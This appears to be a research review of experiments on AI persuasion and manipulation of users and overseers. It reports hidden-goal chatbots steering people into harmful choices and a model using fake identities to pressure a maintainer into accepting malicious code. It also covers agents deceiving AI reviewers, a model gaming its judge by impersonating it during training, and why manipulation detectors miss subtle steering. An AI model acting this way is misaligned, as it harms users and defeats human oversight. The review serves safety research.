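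Some participants had heard the AI argue for a theory. After the conversation, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level, so the new beliefs were easy to reverse minutes after they formed. Correction would usually be harder outside an experiment, where someone would first have to notice the deception. Here it came immediately, from a model that had the full transcript and the persuader's secret instructions.

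### Who would have to require accuracy

The accuracy instruction was a few lines in the system prompt, where a chatbot's operator tells it how to behave. A company that wants its chatbot to inform people can easily add these lines, but someone who wants to spread a falsehood will leave them out. The developer has to protect against that person, and can do so by training the model to refuse.

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four models permission to invent evidence and left the developers' default safety settings in place. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, and when it was instructed to raise belief, belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tried to promote it in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points respectively.

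Retraining a model can remove its developer's restrictions. The research organisation FAR.AI did this to GPT-4o for the first experiment, and anyone with the skill can do the same to a model with downloadable weights. Defending against such a model is then up to the platforms that carry its messages and the people who read them.

A company that uses AI agents internally is better placed, because it writes the agents' instructions and can require accurate reports to overseers. But an agent rewarded in training for winning approval may not follow those instructions, and one that does can still mislead overseers with true statements. A stronger rule would also require the agent to report evidence against its conclusion, and an overseer with access to the full record could check whether it had.

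### Hidden goals in everyday advice

In the experiments so far, the AI argued openly for one side. An adviser that hides its goal more closely resembles an agent that reports on its own work.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking for at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help them. The hidden-goal version's instructions promised it 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The tactics version had the same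 goal and a list of psychological techniques, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Version of GPT-4o | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden-goal version, but the gap is large either way. Because bad choices were also common with the neutral version, a bad choice after a conversation is weak evidence that the adviser was manipulative.

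Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm and that expert tactics add little. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the assistant with the hidden goal was also instructed to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities.

Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. In the purchase decisions, 87% found the hidden-goal version helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. With the tactics version, 29% mentioned such signs, even though it caused no more harm. These figures may understate suspicion, since the researchers never asked about motives directly. They suggest that a detector built to recognise textbook tactics would catch the more obvious manipulation but miss subtler manipulation that is equally harmful.

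Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied the same risk in an experiment with 1,035 people, based on PUPPET, their taxonomy of emotional manipulation. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief before and after talking with GPT-4o. The model had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, such as promoting high-risk investments, and a benign hidden aim or none in others. When the aim was harmful, participants had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01).

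Shen and colleagues then ran the prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on these conversations. Only one of the nine resulting measures was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.14). That measure was a general rating of persuasiveness, not a test for manipulation. The detectors may still recognise manipulative language, since such language doesn't always persuade people and subtle steering can change their beliefs without it. This fits what Akbulut and colleagues found about manipulative cues.

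The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and the participant's starting belief, then predict the final rating. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, but the errors were large. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by 14.3 points on average. Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, so guessing that nobody had changed their mind would have been almost as accurate. Without information about the participants, two of the other models had larger average errors than that guess.

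Such a predictor is too inaccurate for a monitor that has to decide whether a single conversation went wrong. It may still be useful to a persuader, who only needs replies that work slightly better on average over thousands of conversations. The reply-selection method from the 2025 political experiments depends on this kind of small average gain.

### Whether personal information helps

Tailoring arguments to each person made AI systems only slightly more persuasive in the largest test, although many people fear this method. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training models on details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Their 2026 comparison with expert persuaders did not test personalisation.

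The hidden-goal studies don't show whether personalization makes a model more influential. Sabour and colleagues gave all three versions of GPT-4o the participant's personality traits, so they had no version without that information for comparison. Shen and colleagues varied whether the model used a profile of the participant, but they don't report the profile's separate effect on belief. They found that adding profiles did not consistently help models predict how far someone's belief would move.

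Other findings on personalisation conflict. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and that appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the conflicting results, including a study in which a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than humans did. It suggests that the results may depend on how each experiment used personal information.

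Profiles may add so little because a person chatting with a model already tells it what they think and which points they doubt, and the model can respond to those directly. Costello and colleagues did not compare personalised and impersonal versions, but every conversation in their experiments began with the participant's own description of the theory.

Personal information could still help someone decide whom to target. Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart each person's belief in a theory would be after hearing the case for it and after hearing the case against it. The gap averaged 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. The tests of personalisation measured the benefit of tailoring an argument to a given person,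 so they would miss the benefit of choosing whom to target. That omission matters because chatbots can target selectively. Williams and colleagues' chatbots misled only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded them for it.

### What these experiments leave open

Most of the measured effects are immediate, and those that researchers followed up had faded. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 comparison again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Neither hidden-goal study included a follow-up. These experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase a change in belief.

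The fading of persuasion over time offers little protection in oversight, because a reviewer has to stay persuaded only until they approve the work, not until election day as a voter does.

The participants were also paid to take part, and many political conversations lasted around ten minutes or more. People at home may scroll past a chatbot's argument and never read 37 claims about housing policy. An eight-week field experiment offers better evidence on ordinary use. In this respect, though, the laboratory experiments are more like oversight than politics, since a professional reviewer is also paid to read what the AI writes.

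The stakes were low. Participants gave away at most £1, chose between imaginary products or moved a slider. Costello and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were unsure of their views. They also found that public behaviour did not always follow private belief. In their fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would publicly support it by 24 points, but arguments in favour raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and even that increase could be due to chance. A reviewer who has to sign a decision may likewise be more careful than these belief ratings suggest.

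The experiments included expert persuaders but no expert targets. In the 2026 comparison, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). More educated participants were also slightly harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments. Professional reviewers have further advantages, since they can run tests, consult colleagues and ask for the raw data. But they often know less about a piece of work than the agent that produced it, and they may have learned to trust that agent.

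*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to this situation. Participants act as judges who answer a series of questions, talk with an AI assistant about each one and then update their answers. The first four questions establish the assistant as helpful, unhelpful or mixed, and in one experiment the judges also get feedback on the truth. The design tests whether a good record makes an assistant more persuasive, and whether assistants persuade less when they argue for something false. A reviewer who has approved an agent's last fifty changes also risks trusting the next one because of that record.

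## Influence on beliefs outside the laboratory

In everyday use, a chatbot can change someone's mind about a topic only if the topic comes up. Most experiments ensure that it does by paying people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let users choose their own topics and measured how much the chatbot persuaded them.

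### A covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose assistant and paid registered voters from three US states to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In the covert group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used the same assistant without that instruction. In the final survey, one of these two groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

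The assistant had a hidden instruction to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the person was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it relates to many everyday subjects and many Americans probably have no firm view on it. Some results in the table are in standard deviations, which compare the size of an effect with how much people's answers usually vary.

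| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about UBI, when it came up | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

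The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the upper bound of its 95% confidence interval is 0.069, far below the effect of the overt conversation. In a separate test, the assistant's two models had much larger effects: one conversation about UBI shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

Part of the explanation is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up UBI, and did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's version of the platform. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered it.

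But limited exposure explains only part of the gap. Being assigned to the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the intended argument. If the instruction had no effect on anyone who never heard the argument, the effect on those who did was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. On that estimate, limited exposure halved the effect, but people who heard the covert argument still moved only a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation.

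Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the day before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14, although these people were not a random group. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect. Users whose earlier chats put them in the top third for expected openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. The effect also didn't grow across the weekly surveys.

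Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need to raise a topic more often or argue more forcefully to have a large effect, and that users would then be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, but these differences appear only in comparisons between whole groups. If ratings follow a bell curve and one user is picked at random from each group, the user from the covert group would rate the assistant as more persuasive only about 54% of the time. An ordinary customer would probably notice nothing, because they have no control group for comparison.

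The study may overstate what covert instructions would achieve in practice, because the payments and suggested topics created extra opportunities for persuasion. On the other hand, a company could go beyond changing a chatbot's instructions by training the model to persuade or steering it toward biased sources. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have put them on guard.

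### Whether persuasion is missing from the world

Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI has shown in studies, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders, has not appeared outside them. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day and sometimes try to change people's minds. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

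Tadepalli also points to covert foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments have already agreed to pay attention, while voters in a campaign may not. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, versus $100 for traditional methods. By that estimate, making the arguments almost free reduces the total cost by only a quarter to a half.

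The evidence supports this explanation better than it supports the idea that AI persuasion stops working outside experiments. Even if the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied to the campaign's chatbot had each moved 21 percentage points, as far as people did in the overt UBI conversation, the average shift among targeted voters would have been less than 0.4 points, too small to detect given a four-point polling error. Votes are also probably harder to move than views on UBI. The advertisements are weak evidence that AI persuasion fails outside experiments, because they are not conversations and a party can lose an election for many other reasons. The influence operations are weak evidence too, because OpenAI could describe only the ones it had caught.

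If the main obstacle is getting people's attention, AI should be persuasive where people ask to hear arguments. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports an experiment on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and give an award to replies that change their mind. For four months, researchers posted AI-written replies without telling the users. About 17% of the generic replies earned an award, as did 18% of those that drew on guesses about the user's age, politics and other traits, compared with 3% of human replies.

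The comparison has problems. Users later deleted many of the 1,061 posts that the AI accounts had replied to, leaving 478 for analysis. The AI accounts also lied about who they were. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that they posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Some awards may have been for these invented experiences rather than for the arguments. But Linch points out that people who use AI to manipulate others would also lie, which makes the experiment more realistic in that respect.

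Linch still gives more weight to the weak signs of AI persuasion outside the laboratory than to the experiments, and rates current systems as more persuasive than an average person but less so than an average professional persuader. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI systems could soon surpass the best human persuaders. The midterms provide little evidence against that, since they involved only the systems and tactics of 2026.

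### Usage data and incident reports

Companies can also look for signs of influence in their own records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude on whether they could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' own value judgments, or lead users to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because transcripts rarely show what the user went on to believe or do.

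Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of false beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send word for word. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and said they should have listened to their intuition.

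Even a low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues cite about 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 such conversations weekly.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. If a developer trains a model on these ratings, real users may therefore reward harmful replies, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear because the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

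These figures do not measure manipulation, because many of the conversations began with a user who wanted a script or a verdict, and the data can be explained without assuming that the model had a goal of its own. The method would also miss some manipulation. It rates one conversation at a time, so it can't detect influence that builds up over weeks, and it would probably have missed Velez and colleagues' one or two sentences on UBI.

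Incident reports document particular attempts to influence people with AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes several recent kinds of attempt in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to expand recruitment. AISI notes that these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

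In July 2026, during testing by AISI, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where the code is public and outsiders can propose changes. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, the overseer who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. AISI said the model did this "without specific prompting", in a statement quoted at length in Alspach (2026), *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) identified the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and said the attempt caused no real-world harm.

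The incident is evidence of a propensity to manipulate, since a model tried to manipulate a reviewer without being asked. It is much weaker evidence about how well such attempts work, because even if maintainers gave in to half of them, a single attempt would still fail half the time.

### How much missing evidence should count

The absence of reported successes is evidence against effective covert campaigns only to the extent that such campaigns would be discovered. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that one is under way. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 4% if the public would find out about such a campaign 90% of the time, but only to about 26% if the public would find out 20% of the time.

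Crude campaigns are easy to spot. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon covered it. The Reddit experiment was much harder to detect. Its AI accounts replied to more than a thousand posts over four months, and according to *Can AI Change Your View?*, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Monitoring the forum for user reports of AI persuasion would therefore not have revealed the experiment while it was running.

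Tadepalli's argument is reasonable evidence that no large, powerful campaign is already under way, because a campaign that changed millions of votes would probably leave some trace in election results, even if nobody could identify the cause. It is weak evidence against small, targeted campaigns, since influence over one official or one software reviewer would not show up in any poll.

Velez and colleagues propose a more direct test. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could send it the same prompts repeatedly and check whether the answers change. This should work well against a chatbot that pushes everyone in the same direction. The assistant in their study would have been harder to catch because it argued against whatever each user already believed. A new account might not trigger any argument, and arguments for and against UBI would partly cancel out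 in an average over many accounts. Giving the test accounts different histories would help, as would recording both how often a topic comes up and which side the chatbot takes.

### From users to overseers

The weak field result offers overseers little reassurance. Velez and colleagues say that to be persuaded, a person must receive a message and then accept it. Most of their users rarely or never received the message, but a reviewer's job is to read what an agent submits. The agent also doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, because its submission is already about the decision it wants to influence. And an employee usually reviews whatever arrives, whereas a customer who finds a chatbot pushy can switch to another one.

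A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. Before the main study, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably in some conversations and an instruction to be balanced in others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on UBI, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The 0.168 figure is a better starting estimate for the influence of an agent whose report looks neutral but favours its own work. The 0.36 from the overt conversation is closer for an agent that openly argues for approval. Both figures concern opinions about broad issues, whereas a reviewer can often check whether a piece of work is correct.

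Checking an agent's work probably protects a reviewer more than knowing its motive does. After the overt UBI conversation, people were far more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, but their views still shifted. A warning that an agent is seeking approval may therefore have a limited effect. The open-source maintainer, by contrast, could inspect the code itself.

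An agent that also controls what the reviewer can inspect is more dangerous. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI system might shape nearly everything a decision maker sees, as well as what their allies believe, and that the decision maker might be unable to avoid this. Human specialists have long had some of this power over the people they advise. Institutions have mostly managed it by consulting several advisers and keeping other sources of information, but these safeguards work less well if copies of one model write the report, summarise the evidence and answer the reviewer's questions.

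A reviewer's approach to the exchange may also affect how easily an agent persuades them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants talked with an AI that presented itself as either a person or an AI. When participants thought it was an AI, they argued back less, apparently because they didn't expect it to change its mind, and it persuaded them more as a result. This advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. An organisation could try something similar by requiring reviewers to write down objections before they approve anything. However, the participants weren't reviewing work, and a longer exchange would also give the agent more chances to persuade the reviewer.

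Reviewers who have to read a submission may still not read it carefully. A reviewer with fifty changes to approve in a day will skim, so a long argument sways them less, but they rely more on the summary, which the agent usually writes. An AI overseer can process the whole submission, so it misses less of the evidence, but it also takes in everything the agent wrote to influence the verdict.

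## Experiments with AI systems as overseers

An AI overseer may be right to take into account everything an agent writes, since some of it may be a good reason to approve. A good overseer changes its verdict when given a sound argument but not an unsound one. An overseer that never changes its verdict can't correct a mistaken rejection, even when the agent correctly defends good work. One that agrees with whoever spoke last is no better. How often an overseer changes its verdict is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

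### Judging hard legal cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models decide 15 real appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, half for each side. Twenty AI judges then read the facts and one argument from each side, and chose a winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates, and some of the judges were the same model with more or less reasoning.

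Competent judges had disagreed on these cases, so Suttle and Lillis had no agreed answer to score against and instead looked at which advocate had written the winning argument. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the advocacy. The better advocate of a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to just over 90%.

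GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, a small model, was one of the steadiest judges by this measure. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that explain why. In one, they reversed the order in which the judge read the two sides. In the other, they had the judge decide without any arguments, then showed it a single argument for the opposite result.

| Judge | Better advocate's average win rate | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after one opposing argument |
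|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.0% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.8% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68.5% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 61.7% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.9% | 58% | 82% |

(Gemini's last two figures come from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

GPT-5-nano gave way to a single opposing argument 82% of the time, so it was not holding to its own view. When given an argument on each side, it apparently couldn't tell which was stronger and decided almost at random, which favoured no advocate. Gemini and GPT-5.1 had similar scores for a better reason: they usually kept their own view. DeepSeek-chat could tell strong arguments from weak ones but relied heavily on the arguments.

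Some of the reversals are noise. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, and a model that consistent would contradict itself in 8% to 15% of pairs of identical runs. Its 11% reversal rate may therefore be entirely noise. GPT-5-nano's 58% is harder to explain as noise, because its inconsistency without arguments would account for a rate of about 40% at most.

The AI judges were responding at least partly to the law. When an advocate that had seen a summary of the lawyers' real arguments faced a copy of itself that had not, the informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though its win rate was between 51% and 68% and only the largest gap was statistically clear on its own. Some judges were also influenced by the number of arguments, which has less to do with merit. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer, and the Qwen models favoured the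 side that made more. Two law graduates agreed with the AI judges that GPT-5.1 wrote the most persuasive arguments, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, as the AI judges consistently did. However, the graduates are an unreliable standard because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped its verdict 11% of the time when it saw only the opposing argument, and 55% of the time when the prompt also included its earlier verdict and presented the argument as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. This result is especially relevant to overseers that let an agent reply.

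### When the agent can answer its reviewer

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent made a proposal and another reviewed it against a written standard. The three settings were a business proposal reviewed for compliance with data protection rules, computer code reviewed for security, and a research report checked against the plan its authors had registered in advance. Every proposal contained grounds for rejection. The researchers told the proposer to win approval by persuasion or by deception in some runs, but not in the control runs.

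Deception raised approval by 35.5 percentage points and persuasion by 17.7 in runs where the proposer made the requested kind of attempt and followed its other instructions. Across all runs, including those where the proposer refused or broke the rules, the increases were 31.2 points for deception and 18.9 for persuasion. Because the proposers acted on instructions, these figures measure how well the attempts worked, not how likely the proposers were to make them unprompted.

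The influenced runs also had an advantage unrelated to the quality of the influence, because the reviewer had more chances to approve. A control run ended at the reviewer's first decision, whereas an influenced run continued after a rejection, with up to four messages from each side. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of the time and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval over four decisions is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, a rise of more than 13 points without any persuasion. Decisions within one conversation are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how large the effect could be. The comparison between deception and persuasion is safer, since both had the extra chances. Over all runs, deception added about 12 points more than persuasion.

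Outside an experiment, an agent may well be able to resubmit rejected work. An organisation that counts only final approvals would not see how many attempts each approval took. It should also log rejections and send repeated submissions to a fresh reviewer.

### Debate as a safeguard

An overseer could hear from an opponent as well as from the agent. In a typical debate, researchers assign opposing answers to two copies of a model, let them argue for about three rounds, and ask a less capable or less informed judge which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The theory of competing senders offers some support, provided the opponent can access the evidence. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right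 or wrong, and the judge can question the model.

Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text hidden from the judge, and non-expert human judges answered questions about it with up to 88% accuracy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also tested questions where the debaters had no such advantage. On those, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

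Judges often start with a view of their own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

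Those averages combine sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth with sessions in which it argued for a falsehood. Judges reached the correct answer about 84% of the time in the first group and 37% in the second. Debate, at 70%, falls between the two, so it loses some accuracy when the consultant is right and gains much more when the consultant is wrong. On these figures, debate is the better choice unless the consultant argues for the truth more than about 70% of the time. That threshold would shift in practice, because people would trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right.

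AI judges without assigned personalities were about as accurate as the people in these debates. GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants, its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%.

Later results are less encouraging for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological developments. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

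| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically clear, and the others are not. The human figures come from about 92 judges, so 58% is not clearly better than guessing between two answers. When Carro and colleagues added people who read debates before a group discussion, accuracy was 61%, a result that guessing would be unlikely to produce. Consultancy again did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

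The results for people and AI judges differed partly because the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy had little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. However, instructing a model to hold a false belief is a poor substitute for a real belief, because a model that sticks to it may only be following the instruction.

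### Training a model against a critic

Training is a harder test of debate than a single exchange because the agent has thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and never saw the correct answers. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and received a higher reward in that role when the judge rejected the solution.

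Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. The model learned to include comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker supplied the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which matters more than the small gain because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

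The critic also learned to influence the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with people, limiting length also removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, so length may sway both human and AI judges. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless the designers restrict it.

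Telling the critic to be honest didn't work either. When instructed to confirm correct solutions, it ended up attacking them just like a critic with openly adversarial instructions, because it was rewarded for rejection. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, the critic began bluffing and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut the critique offset much of the damage.

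Mathematics suits debate because a judge can check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be harder to spot in subjective fields.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Short exchanges can't settle a dispute about a very large piece of work, so in the theory of debate the two sides narrow the dispute down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coder and an AI reviewer. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the code uses a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

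Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, so that both sides know there is an error but neither can find it. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that look equally plausible, and one is false. An honest opponent who has to challenge one step can only guess, and will miss the false one 99 times out of 100. The judge then sees the challenge fail and sides with the liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, such obfuscated arguments arose without anyone planning them.

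Their solution no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how probable each one is. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose stated probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the error, the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses.

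The protocol can reject honest arguments. If a claim needs all 100 steps to be true, and the estimator gives each an independent 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. A prover who can't confirm the steps one by one loses even if every step is true. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. It rejects the claim when the only available argument is unstable. For an overseer, this is a safer mistake than accepting a false argument, but it would block some good work.

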